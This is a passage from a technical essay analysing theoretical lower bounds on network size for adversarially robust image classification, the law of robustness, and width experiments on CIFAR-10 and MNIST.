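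The classes are also well separated. Two points with different labels have different grid positions, so at least one of their first $d-1$ coordinates differs by $1/K$, which is at least $2\varepsilon$ and therefore more than $2\delta$. A robust classifier exists because an attacker can move each grid coordinate only by less than half the spacing. Rounding to the nearest grid value therefore recovers $i$, and a lookup table for $\phi$ then gives the label.

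But the hyperplane fails completely. The attacker can push any point from one side of it to the other, because $\varepsilon_0<\delta$, so its robust error is 100%. Any other classifier faces a similar problem at the centred point

$$\tilde x(i)=\Big(\frac{i_1}{K},\ \dots,\ \frac{i_{d-1}}{K},\ \frac12\Big).$$

The centred point $\tilde x(i)$ lies within $\delta$ of $x_\phi(i)$ whatever label $\phi$ assigns, so a classifier that is robust at $x_\phi(i)$ must give $\tilde x(i)$ the label $\phi(i)$. The centred points are the same for every $\phi$, so a robust classifier has to reproduce $\phi$ from their positions alone.

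This argument does not depend on how $\delta$ compares with $\varepsilon$, because the shift can be made smaller than any given radius. Robust memorization, by contrast, needs fewer parameters as $\delta/\varepsilon$ falls.

For the $\ell_2$ norm, Li and colleagues replace the grid with a packing, a largest possible set of points in the $(d-1)$-dimensional unit ball that are all at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. This packing has at least $(2\varepsilon)^{-(d-1)}$ points, and the rest of the argument is the same.

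The idea has a forerunner. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, drew a random string $z$ of $n$ bits, took a random function $g$ from such strings to a single bit, and set

$$x=(\varepsilon\,g(z),\ z),\qquad y=g(z).$$

On clean data, a classifier that reads the first coordinate is always right. If an attacker erases that coordinate, the classifier has to compute $g(z)$ itself. For a random $g$, no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing unless it runs for exponential time. Nakkiran measured complexity by running time, whereas Li and colleagues count parameters. He also acknowledged that such a distribution is "unlikely to appear in Nature", and the same is true of the grid.

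### The proof that small networks fail

By the theorem, there is a labeling $\phi$ for which every ReLU network with fewer than about $K^{(d-1)/6}$ parameters has a robust test error above a fixed constant. The proof assumes that for every $\phi$, some network with at most $M$ parameters has a robust test error of at most $\alpha=10\%$. It then shows that $M$ must be at least about $m^{1/6}=K^{(d-1)/6}$, where $m=K^{d-1}$ is the number of grid points.

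If the error had to be exactly zero, the proof would be short, because the networks would produce every labeling of the $m$ centred points and their VC dimension would therefore be at least $m$. When some errors are allowed, there may be no large set for which the networks produce every labeling, so Li and colleagues use a counting argument.

1. **Build one network for all labelings.** Bounds on VC dimension apply to a single architecture with adjustable parameters, but the networks for different $\phi$ may have different architectures. Li and colleagues therefore use an enveloping network, with $M-1$ hidden layers of $M$ units each and about $M^3$ parameters. With suitable parameters, it can compute whatever any network of size $M$ computes.

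2. **Count the correct subsets.** For each $\phi$, the enveloping network can label at least $(1-\alpha)m$ centred points correctly. Let $V=m/2$. At least $\binom{(1-\alpha)m}{V}$ subsets of $V$ points then have no wrong label. Adding this up over all $2^m$ functions $\phi$ counts some labelled subsets repeatedly, since $2^{m-V}$ functions agree on any given labels for $V$ points. Dividing by that number leaves at least $2^V\binom{(1-\alpha)m}{V}$ different labelled subsets.

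3. **Find one subset with many labelings.** There are $\binom{m}{V}$ subsets of $V$ points, so at least one of them receives at least the average number of labelings, which is

$$\frac{2^V\binom{(1-\alpha)m}{V}}{\binom{m}{V}}\ \ge\ \big(2(1-2\alpha)\big)^V=1.6^V.$$

4. **Compare with the growth function.** The growth function is the largest number of labelings that a family can produce on $V$ points. If the family has VC dimension $D$ and $D$ is less than $V$, the growth function is at most $(eV/D)^D$. At $D=V/10$ this equals $(10e)^{V/10}$, or about $1.39^V$, which is too small. The VC dimension of the enveloping network must therefore be greater than $V/10=m/20$.

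5. **Convert VC dimension to size.** A ReLU network with $W$ parameters has a VC dimension of at most order $W^2$. The enveloping network has $W\approx M^3$, so $M^6$ must be at least of order $m/20$. Hence $M=\Omega\big(K^{(d-1)/6}\big)$.

The last step relies on a limit to how many labelings a network with a given number of parameters can produce. For fixed inputs, the network's outputs are piecewise polynomials in the weights, and a collection of polynomials in $W$ variables can have only a limited number of sign patterns. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses this to show that a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at most order $WL\log W$. It also shows that some networks come close to this limit. A second bound in the paper, of order $WU$ for a network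 with $U$ units, implies a bound of order $W^2$ at any depth.

The grid points don't have to be equally likely. If every set of points has at least $\mu_0$ times the probability it would have under the uniform distribution, then the minimum robust error is at least $\mu_0$ times the minimum under the uniform distribution. Some condition like this is necessary, because a small network could achieve low robust error on a distribution that put nearly all its weight on ten grid points.

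### Small networks barely beat a constant guess

The 10% figure comes from the counting method. The argument above fails at $\alpha=25\%$, where $2(1-2\alpha)$ falls to 1. A different count, which Li and colleagues use in another proof, works for any error below one half. Their rough estimates cover only small $\alpha$, but sharper estimates extend the result up to one half.

The Hamming distance between two labelings is the number of points on which they differ. If every $\phi$ has a network with robust error of at most $\alpha$, then every $\phi$ lies within Hamming distance $\alpha m$ of a labeling that the family can produce. Each of those labelings accounts for only the functions $\phi$ in the Hamming ball around it, and the size of that ball is

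$$\sum_{i\le\alpha m}\binom{m}{i}\ \le\ 2^{H(\alpha)m},\qquad H(\alpha)=-\alpha\log_2\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

To cover all $2^m$ functions, the family must produce at least $2^{(1-H(\alpha))m}$ labelings. A family with VC dimension $D\le m/2$ can produce at most $2^{H(D/m)m}$. Therefore

$$H(D/m)\ \ge\ 1-H(\alpha).$$

The entropy $H(\alpha)$ equals 1 only at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. For any smaller $\alpha$, the right-hand side is positive, so $D$ must be at least a fixed fraction of $m$. That fraction is about 12% for an error of 10%, about 0.3% for an error of 40%, and about 0.0017% for an error of 49%. Even the last fraction puts the bound only five orders of magnitude below $m$, which is negligible when $m$ is exponential in $d$.

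The lower bound on the error under attack can't be higher than one half, because a classifier that always outputs the more common label is wrong on at most half of the points, and no attack can change its output. So on the hard grid, a network of less than exponential size can barely do better under attack than one that ignores its input.

The board with sixteen points is a small example of the same count. A linear classifier divides the board along a straight line, and lines can produce at most 242 labelings of sixteen points. Each of these is within two errors of $1+16+120=137$ labelings, including itself, so together they cover at most $242\times137=33{,}154$ of the 65,536 labelings. For the other 32,382 or more, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least $3/16$, although one linear classifier has no clean error.

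The count also shows that almost all labelings are hard when $D$ is far below $m$, because the Hamming balls then cover a vanishing share of all labelings. Choosing $\phi$ by flipping a coin for each grid point would therefore almost certainly give a hard distribution.

### How many parameters are enough

Exponential size is always sufficient. For any two classes $A$ and $B$ in the unit cube that are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, Li and colleagues start from the function

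$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}.$$

The function $f^*$ equals $1$ on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$. If an attacker moves a point of $A$ by at most $c\varepsilon$, the new point is still at least $(2-c)\varepsilon$ from $B$, so $f^*$ is at least $1-c$ there. A network whose output always differs from $f^*$ by less than $1-c$ therefore still gets every label right.

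The function changes by at most $1/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance. It is nearly constant on small cells with sides of about $(1-c)\varepsilon$, and a network can approximate it cell by cell. This takes

$$\tilde O\Big(\big((1-c)\varepsilon\big)^{-d}\Big)$$

parameters and gives a robust test error of zero. In 2020, Yang and colleagues had inferred from a function of this kind that robustness is not inherently hard and that the fault lies with training algorithms. The hard grid exposes a gap in that inference: $f^*$ always exists, but a small network may be unable to approximate it.

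For the hard grid itself, the exponent in the lower bound can be improved. The enveloping network is wasteful, because it turns $M$ parameters into $M^3$. Instead, one can count the possible architectures directly. A network with $M$ parameters has at most $M$ units besides its $d$ inputs, so there are at most about $(M+d+1)^{2M}$ ways to connect them. Each architecture has a VC dimension of at most order $M^2$, and the number of architectures is too small to matter next to the number of labelings that each can produce. This gives

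$$M=\Omega\big(K^{(d-1)/2}\big).$$

The exponent $(d-1)/2$ is tight, at least for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A ReLU network can first undo the attack by passing each grid coordinate through a staircase function with $K$ flat steps, using about $K$ units per coordinate. It can then label the $m$ known points with the ordinary memorizer of Vardi and colleagues, which needs about $\sqrt m$ parameters. The total is about $K^{(d-1)/2}$ parameters, up to factors that are polynomial in $d$.

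This saving from $m$ to $\sqrt m$ requires very deep networks with extremely precise weights. In the method Bartlett and colleagues describe, the binary digits of one weight store many labels, and successive layers read them out. With a modest number of layers $L$, the bound $WL\log W$ implies that the network needs nearly $m$ parameters.

### Other kinds of model

The proof relies on ReLU networks only when it converts VC dimension to network size. The bound therefore stays exponential for any family of networks whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Li and colleagues point out that these families include networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial activation functions.

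The theorem does not apply to some families of classifiers. For example, $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(\omega x))$ has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable $\omega$ can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. This requires unlimited precision in $\omega$, so the exception is only theoretical.

On a computer, parameters have a fixed number of bits, and the VC dimension is then unnecessary. A model with a fixed architecture and $n$ parameters of 32 bits can compute at most $2^{32n}$ different functions. For a robust error of 10%, the Hamming-ball count requires at least $2^{0.53m}$ labelings, so

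$$n\ \ge\ \frac{0.53\,m}{32}\ \approx\ \frac{m}{60}.$$

This holds for any kind of model, including the sine.

### Li and Li's version of the bound

Li and Li restated the lower bound under the assumptions of their theorem on CGRO classifiers: the data are bounded, the classes are well separated, and some clean classifier of polynomial size fails under attack. They claim that for some distribution with these properties, every network of less than exponential size has a robust test error above a fixed constant.

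The hard grid already proves this, because its points lie in the unit cube, its classes are more than $2\delta$ apart, and its hyperplane is a two-parameter classifier with no clean error and 100% robust error. *Does Order Matter* cites the two papers as separate accounts of robust generalization, which is accurate for their contents as a whole, but the exponential bound in the later paper needs no new hard data.

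Li and Li present their theorem as a generalization beyond linearly separable data, and their proof takes a different route. They start from a clean classifier and try to plant a hard set at its decision boundary:

1. A ReLU network with $n$ hidden units has at most $2^n$ linear regions, so there is a region in which the decision boundary is flat.
2. On this flat piece, they pack points that are $2\delta$ apart. They then shift each point slightly to one side or the other, according to an arbitrary labeling.
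3. They count labelings with Hamming balls, as above.

The second step needs exponentially many points, and the flat piece has room for them only if it is wide compared with $\delta$. Li and Li assert that it is but do not show it. The limit on the number of regions does not guarantee this width. With $n=d^2$ hidden units, it allows so many regions that the average one fills only $2^{-d^2}$ of the cube's volume, which corresponds to a side of about $2^{-d}$.

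For some clean classifiers, no hard set exists. Suppose a network outputs $+1$ only inside one box far narrower than $\delta$, all positive points lie in the box, and all negative points lie a little more than $2\delta$ away from it. The network classifies the clean data perfectly, but an attacker can push every positive point out of the box, so all of Li and Li's assumptions hold. Yet a network that outputs $+1$ everywhere within slightly more than $\delta$ of the box is robust and hardly any larger. The theorem therefore holds for some distributions with a small clean classifier, but the existence of an accurate, fragile classifier does not always mean that a robust one must be exponentially large.

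### The size of the bound at CIFAR-10's dimension

When $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon$ is the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$, the value of $1/(2\varepsilon)$ is 15.9. This gives $K=15$ and a grid spacing of $1/15$, or 17 brightness steps out of 255.

The grid points are valid digital images. In each one, 3,071 of the colour values come from the list 17, 34, 51, ..., 255. The last value is 128 if the label is $+1$ and 127 if it is $-1$, which corresponds to a shift $\varepsilon_0$ of half a brightness step. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can hide the label by changing the last value by one step, but cannot make two images of different classes identical, because they differ by at least 17 in some other value.

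There are $15^{3071}$ such images, or about $10^{3612}$. The different versions of the argument give these lower bounds on the number of parameters, up to constants in the first two rows:

| Argument | Parameters needed | $d=3{,}072$, $K=15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enveloping network (Li and colleagues) | $K^{(d-1)/6}$ | $10^{602}$ |
| Direct count of architectures | $K^{(d-1)/2}$ | $10^{1806}$ |
| Any fixed architecture with 32-bit parameters, 10% error | $K^{d-1}/60$ | $10^{3610}$ |

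The constants do not lower the bounds enough for small networks to suffice. In the first row, for example, the factor of 20 from the proof is under a sixth root, so it changes the bound by less than a factor of two. Even the weakest bound grows fast, like $2^{0.65d}$, while all the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had fewer than $10^9$ parameters.

These numbers all describe a grid in the same space as CIFAR-10 images, not CIFAR-10 itself, and the calculation uses only the dimension and the radius. Almost every image on the grid looks like random noise, and its label is set by a coin flip that is visible only in the last colour value. A learner couldn't infer the labels of unseen grid images from the ones it had seen, however large its network. Photographs of frogs, by contrast, resemble one another, and people recognize them from shapes that survive a change of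 8 brightness steps. If photographs occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than 3,072, the comparable bound of Li and colleagues is exponential only in that smaller number.

Trained networks also do far better on CIFAR-10 than any small network could on the hard grid. Always guessing the same one of the ten equally common classes gives 10% robust accuracy, while the best model in Bunzel's compilation reaches about 75%. Classifying these photographs robustly is clearly not hard in the way the grid is, though the remaining quarter of the images could still require a much larger network.

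## How the size gap is meant to explain adversarial training

Together, the two theorems sort accurate classifiers by how many parameters they need. The last column gives the sizes for the hard grid in CIFAR-10's dimension, with 50,000 training images.

| Classifier | Robust training error | Robust test error | Parameters | Hard grid, $d=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on clean data | any | high | $\mathrm{poly}(d)$, by assumption | 2 |
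| CGRO | low | high | $\mathrm{poly}(d)+\tilde O(Nd)$ are enough | roughly $10^8$ |
| Robust on new data | low | low | $\exp(\Omega(d))$ are necessary for some data | at least $10^{602}$ |

Suppose someone trains a billion-parameter network on the hard grid until it resists every attack on its training images and classifies clean images well. That network must be a CGRO classifier, because no network of that size is robust on new data. According to the size explanation, something similar happens with photographs.

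### The premises of the inference

1. Classes of real images are more than $2\delta$ apart, so a robust classifier exists. This is an assumption about real data, and measured distances between images support it.
2. Some network of practical size classifies clean images accurately. This is also an assumption about real data, and experiments bear it out.
3. With about $Nd$ more parameters, such a network can also resist every attack on its $N$ training images. This is proved.
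4. For some well-separated data with a small clean classifier, low robust test error needs exponentially many parameters. This is proved.
5. Photographs are enough like those data that every network of practical size has a substantial robust test error. This is an assumption about real data.
6. Adversarial training finds a network with low clean test error and low robust training error. This is a claim about training, and experiments on CIFAR-10 roughly support it.

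The conclusion is that adversarial training produces a CGRO classifier because the network is too small to be robust.

Premises 5 and 6 are enough for this conclusion. Low clean test error and low robust training error are two of the three properties of a CGRO classifier, and the third, high robust test error, follows from the assumed difficulty of photographs. The theorems show that premise 5 is possible and consistent with perfect robust training accuracy, but neither makes it likely that photographs are difficult in this way.

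The explanation also depends on how much robust error a network's size makes unavoidable. If the best network of a given size had a robust test error of 5% and adversarial training produced one with 50%, the network would be too small to be fully robust, but its size would explain only a tenth of the error.

Li and colleagues make their strongest claim in their discussion of implications, where they conjecture that the drop in robust test accuracy is "not due to limitations of existing algorithms". This would rule out the algorithms as a rival cause, while their own phrase "may stem from" and Li and Li's later "may lead" leave that possibility open. Li and Li also analyze training dynamics alongside network size. In their summary for lay readers, however, they state without hedging that a fully robust classifier "requires much more complex representations". This is wrong as a general statement,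 since the lower bound holds only for some distributions.

### Why robustness might cost clean accuracy

A CGRO classifier can be as accurate on clean images as the classifier it builds on, so the three sizes don't explain why adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points. Nakkiran had already proposed a reason based on the limits of simple classifiers.

In his example, each of $k$ coordinates equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier adds up the coordinates and takes the sign. With $k=100{,}000$, the sum favours the right label by 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by $\tfrac12$ can shift the sum by 50,000. The classifier then stays correct only if more than three quarters of the coordinates equal the label,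 which becomes exponentially unlikely as $k$ grows. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is correct 51% of the time even under attack, but it is also wrong on 49% of clean inputs.

Linear classifiers that add up more coordinates are more accurate but less robust. A slightly more complex classifier avoids this trade-off by rounding each coordinate to $\pm1$ before adding, which undoes the attack completely. The trade-off comes from restricting the classifier to be linear, since the data allow both accuracy and robustness.

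Nakkiran distinguished three possible reasons why robust learning fails. A robust classifier may take more examples to learn, more computation to find, or more capacity to represent. He noted that these reasons overlap. For example, gradient descent might settle on functions that are too simple to be robust even when the network could represent more robust ones, which he thought could count as a failure of both computation and capacity.

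Later experiments fit that mixed case. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to gradient-based attacks such as PGD tends to improve when models learn more complex functions. Against Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's output scores, models that learned simpler functions could do better. These experiments concern the complexity of the learned function, which can change while the number of parameters stays the same.

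### The law of robustness

A better-known result also ties robustness to size, but it asks for far fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the largest change in the output of $f$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. They take $N$ random examples and a family of functions with $n$ parameters. With high probability, every $f$ in the family satisfies

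$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le s^2-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\Big(\frac{\tau}{s}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{n}}\Big).$$

Here $s^2$ is the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. A function whose training error is below $s^2$ has begun to fit the noise, and $\tau$ measures how much noise it has fit. About $N$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but the function's Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping that constant bounded as $d$ grows takes about $Nd$ parameters.

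The theorem has three assumptions. The noise level is positive. The parameters are at most polynomially large, and the function changes smoothly with them. Finally, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average:

$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both qualify.

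The formula comes from estimating how likely a fixed function $f$ is to fit random labels $\pm1$ on the training points. Under isoperimetry, $f$ cannot often be close to both $+1$ and $-1$, so the rarer of the two values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Roughly half the labels require that value, so $f$ fits them all with probability about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A family with $n$ parameters contains about $e^n$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit only if $n$ is at least about $Nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L\ge\sqrt{Nd/n}$.

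### Why a smooth fit is not robust generalization

The threshold of $Nd$ parameters is familiar from robust memorization, and Bubeck and Sellke's own example shows that the resemblance is no accident. They take training points on a sphere, which are very likely all more than 1 apart, and define

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. This function fits every label with $N(d+1)$ parameters, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with $d$. But at almost every new point on the sphere it is exactly zero, so it makes no prediction there. A smooth fit can therefore be useless on new data. Conversely, a steep slope in a region that no attacked input can reach raises the Lipschitz constant without causing a single error. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error a "fantastic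 open problem".

A deeper mismatch is that the law and the exponential lower bound never cover the same data. The lower bound assumes well-separated classes. In that case the input determines the label, so $s^2=0$ and the law doesn't apply. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating $s^2$ as the difficult part of a real problem, roughly the clean error of a good model. They expect that a version of the law without noise would require studying how learning algorithms behave, not only what networks can represent.

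They estimate, in a calculation they call "highly speculative", that a robust network for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million larger photographs, would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. The law is much less restrictive for CIFAR-10. WideResNet-34-10 has 46.2 million parameters, which gives $\sqrt{Nd/n}\approx1.8$, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of that size could be almost as smooth as one with $Nd$ parameters.

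The law suggests a reason for robust overfitting in the narrow sense, which a shortage of parameters alone cannot explain. A network of fixed size can stay smooth until its training error reaches the noise level, but it has to become steeper if training continues. Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments as support.

### Extensions of the law

For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness, because multiplying all outputs by ten changes it without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the average distance from a new input to the decision boundary. The paper proves that a classifier needs about $Nd$ parameters to keep this distance large while fitting the training data better than any classifier in its family can fit new data. This measure is closer to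 robust test error because it concerns new inputs. However, it also counts the distance for misclassified inputs, and the average can be large even when many inputs lie within $\delta$ of the boundary.

Other work relaxes the assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for networks with one hidden layer. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allows data with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. The bound stays the same if the number of parameters, times a logarithm, is at most about $61N$. That is about 3 million for CIFAR-10, well below the size of WideResNet-34-10. For larger networks, Peter proves a weaker bound, under which a smooth fit requires only about $N\sqrt d$ parameters. He also notes a 2023 result of Bombari and colleagues, in which models with a fixed random first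 layer remained fragile at every size. Adding the parameters the law requires may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

*Does Order Matter* tries to connect the law to the robust generalization gap. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and clean training loss $\hat R$, it proves that

$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ \ge\ s^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\delta\big)^2.$$

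An attack within $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, which limits the robust training loss, and no function can have a test loss below the noise level. Together, these facts give a lower bound on the gap between the two losses. For a perfect fit, however, the bound is $s^2-L^2\delta^2$, which is largest when $\delta=0$ and there is no attack. The bound therefore reflects ordinary overfitting to noisy labels, but not any increase in the gap caused by attacks.

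The paper's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant also does not directly involve the number of parameters. If the bound is not localized to functions with small loss, it is of order $N^{1/d}$, the same as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For CIFAR-10, $N^{1/d}$ is about 1.004. The bound therefore adds very little evidence that a shortage of parameters causes the gap.

### Simple features before robust ones

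Another account considers both network size and which network training produces. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study two-layer networks that minimize the ordinary training loss, without attacks. They assume that a network of width $W_0$ can fit every training label with a margin $yf(x)$ of at least $c_0$. They also assume that, for some perturbed copy of the training set, no network of that width has an average margin above $c_1$ on the original and perturbed images together, where $c_1$ is much smaller than $c_0$.

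Then every wider network that minimizes the clean loss has a robust test error of at least about

$$\frac{c_0-2c_1}{dW_0},$$

up to constants and some smaller corrections. The denominator is roughly the largest output that a network of width $W_0$ can produce when its parameters lie between $-1$ and 1. Minimizing the clean loss favours large margins, and if simple features provide them, the network has little reason to learn the complex features that would survive an attack.

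This explains the fragility of ordinary networks better than it explains adversarial training, where the attacker destroys fragile features before the network can use them. Size is also only part of the explanation, since the bound applies to networks of every width above $W_0$ that are trained in the same way.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested adversarial training on artificial data with both simple and complex features. For small attack radii, the trained networks relied only on the simple features. For larger radii, a robust classifier had to use both kinds, but adversarial training produced a trivial classifier with 50% accuracy.

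### Predictions that separate the explanations

Let $e(n)$ be the lowest robust test error that any network with $n$ parameters can have on a given distribution, for a fixed type of architecture. The robust test error of a trained network $\hat f$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal L^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal D}(\hat f)=e(n)+\Big[\mathcal L^{p,\delta}_{\mathcal D}(\hat f)-e(n)\Big].$$

The floor $e(n)$ does not depend on the number of training examples or the training method. The size explanation requires $e(n)$ to be a large part of the error for networks of practical size. If real data are much easier than the worst case, $e(n)$ is small, and the excess in brackets must come from a shortage of data or from training that picks the wrong network.

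| What changes | Parameters are the limit | Data are the limit | Training is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Robust test accuracy can keep rising after robust training accuracy reaches 100% | It levels off once the network fits the training set | It may move either way |
| More data | It levels off at $1-e(n)$ | It keeps rising | It rises only if the new data change which network training picks |
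| New training method | No method gets past $1-e(n)$ | Gains are small unless the method brings in new information | It can rise a great deal |

Enlarging the network is a less decisive test than it looks. On a hard grid with $m$ points and random labels, a learner knows nothing about the labels it has not seen, so its expected robust test error is at least

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac Nm\Big),$$

whatever the size of its network. With 50,000 examples and $m\approx10^{3612}$, this is one half. In the very example that proves the size gap, extra parameters alone would therefore not help. Yu, Miao and colleagues prove a related result for clean accuracy: some data that a network of width $W_0$ can represent need about $dW_0$ training examples, or some minimizer of the training loss will generalize poorly. A need for parameters can thus bring a need for data with it.

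Steady gains from larger networks would also suggest a much milder shortage of parameters than the theorem describes. On the hard grid, a model with 32-bit parameters needs about $10^{3607}$ of them to beat guessing by even one percentage point.

Adding training data while keeping the network's size fixed distinguishes a shortage of parameters from a shortage of data more clearly. With enough examples, the network's training and test errors nearly coincide, so the robust generalization gap eventually closes. If parameters are the limit, it closes because robust training accuracy falls, as the network can no longer memorize every example, whereas if data are the limit, it closes because robust test accuracy rises.

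Changing only the training method is the most direct test of the 2022 conjecture. No network of size $n$ can have a robust error below $e(n)$, so each improvement lowers the upper limit on $e(n)$. For the network used by Rice and colleagues, early stopping already puts that limit at 43.2%, though it would be higher if PGD missed any attacks.

Experiments can only lower this upper limit. A high error after many attempts might mean that the floor is high or that nobody has found the right method. Training on the test images as well wouldn't measure the floor either, because a network with enough parameters could memorize those too.

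## What happens when networks are made larger

If adversarially trained networks lack robustness on new images because they have too few parameters, larger networks trained on the same images should be more robust. Li and Li (2023) tested this to support the size explanation in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, an early version of their 2025 paper. The larger networks resisted more attacks, but a hundredfold increase in parameters raised robust test accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

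### A hundredfold increase on CIFAR-10

Li and Li trained WideResNet-34 at four widths. The widen factor multiplies the number of filters in almost every layer, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of that factor. They trained each network against PGD at radius 8/255 for 200 passes through the same 50,000 images. In the table below, the parameter counts follow from the architecture, and the last column gives the robust generalization gap.

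| Widen factor | Parameters | Clean test | Robust test | Robust training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 million | 82.56% | 43.39% | 64.19% | 20.8 points |
| 2 | 1.86 million | 84.92% | 43.74% | 79.82% | 36.1 points |
| 5 | 11.6 million | 85.83% | 46.25% | 97.37% | 51.1 points |
| 10 | 46.2 million | 86.05% | 50.08% | 99.57% | 49.5 points |

Li and Li read these results as showing a gap that stays large at first and then gradually shrinks as networks grow. That reading is generous for CIFAR-10, where the gap more than doubles between factors 1 and 5 and the shrinkage is 1.6 points between two networks. The gap is also a misleading measure of progress here, because it is smallest for the smallest network, which is the easiest to attack. That network's gap is small because it already fails on more than a third of its training images.

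The training column fits the claim that robust memorization takes few parameters. At factor 5, the network resists attacks on 97% of its training images with about 230 parameters per image, far fewer than the 3,072 per image implied by $Nd$.

The test results support the size explanation less well. The smallest network seems too small even to fit its training set. Enlarging it removed that problem and raised robust training accuracy by 35 points, but robust accuracy on new images rose by less than seven points.

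More than half of the improvement on test images came in the last step, from factor 5 to factor 10, when robust training accuracy had almost no room left to rise. This detail does favour the network-size explanation, because test accuracy should have levelled off around there if data were the only limit. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and other researchers who train the same architecture do not find a similar later rise.

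### Small networks on MNIST

For handwritten digits, Li and Li used a small convolutional network that, at factor 1, has one filter in its first layer, two in its second and a hidden layer of 32 units. The radius was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At factors 1, 4 and 8, adversarial training produced networks that give the same answer for every image, with a robust training accuracy of 11.7%. At factor 12, robust accuracy jumped to 99.3% on training images and 77.96% on test images, and at factor 16 it was 99.5% and 83.43%. Here the gap between training and test accuracy did shrink, from 21 points to 16.

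Mądry and colleagues had seen the same collapse in 2017, when they started with a network twice as wide as Li and Li's smallest and kept doubling its width. Their main MNIST network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, corresponds to factor 32 on Li and Li's scale and reached 89.3% against their strongest attack. Judging by the results of 78%, 83% and 89%, width seems to keep helping on MNIST, though the results aren't strictly comparable because the training differed.

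Both papers put the collapse down to a lack of capacity. Small networks can learn to classify clean digits, as Mądry and colleagues note, but against a strong attacker they have to give up clean accuracy to get any robustness at all. I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶e̶ ̶c̶a̶s̶e̶ ̶of MNIST this is doubtful, because two filters are enough to undo most of the attack. Pixels in MNIST are mostly close to black (0) or white (1). An attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white pixel at least 0.7, so the function

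$$\sigma(x-0.3)-\sigma(x-0.7)$$

is 0 for every black pixel and 0.4 for every white one, whatever the attacker does. The pooling step that follows, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, does not spoil this. Apart from grey pixels at the edges of strokes, the rest of the network would then see a clean image at half the resolution. At factor 8 the network has eight filters in its first layer, sixteen in its second and 256 hidden units, which should be plenty for recognizing digits in such images.

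So the networks that collapsed could probably represent a fairly robust classifier, but training failed to find it. The abruptness of the change also suggests this. Going from factor 8 to factor 12 roughly doubles the number of parameters, and it is hard to see why a network half the size of one that resists attacks on 99% of its training images would be too small to represent anything better than a constant answer.

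### The same widths with a different loss

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at widths 1, 5 and 10. They also varied how much weight the loss gives to robustness. For each training image, the network minimizes

$$\mathrm{loss}(x_i)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\delta}\big[\mathrm{loss}(x')-\mathrm{loss}(x_i)\big].$$

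At $\lambda=1$ the clean losses cancel, leaving ordinary adversarial training. A larger $\lambda$ trains the network more strongly to give the same answer throughout the ball. TRADES uses a similar formula with a different penalty, usually with $\lambda=6$. Wu and colleagues trained each network three times, for 100 passes each time, and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD. The table gives robust test accuracy, with the best $\lambda$ for each width in brackets.

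| Training | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\lambda=1$ | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial training, best $\lambda$ | 49.24% (1.25) | 54.36% (1.75) | 55.78% (2) |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| TRADES, best $\lambda$ | 48.01% (9) | 55.61% (12) | 56.43% (18) |

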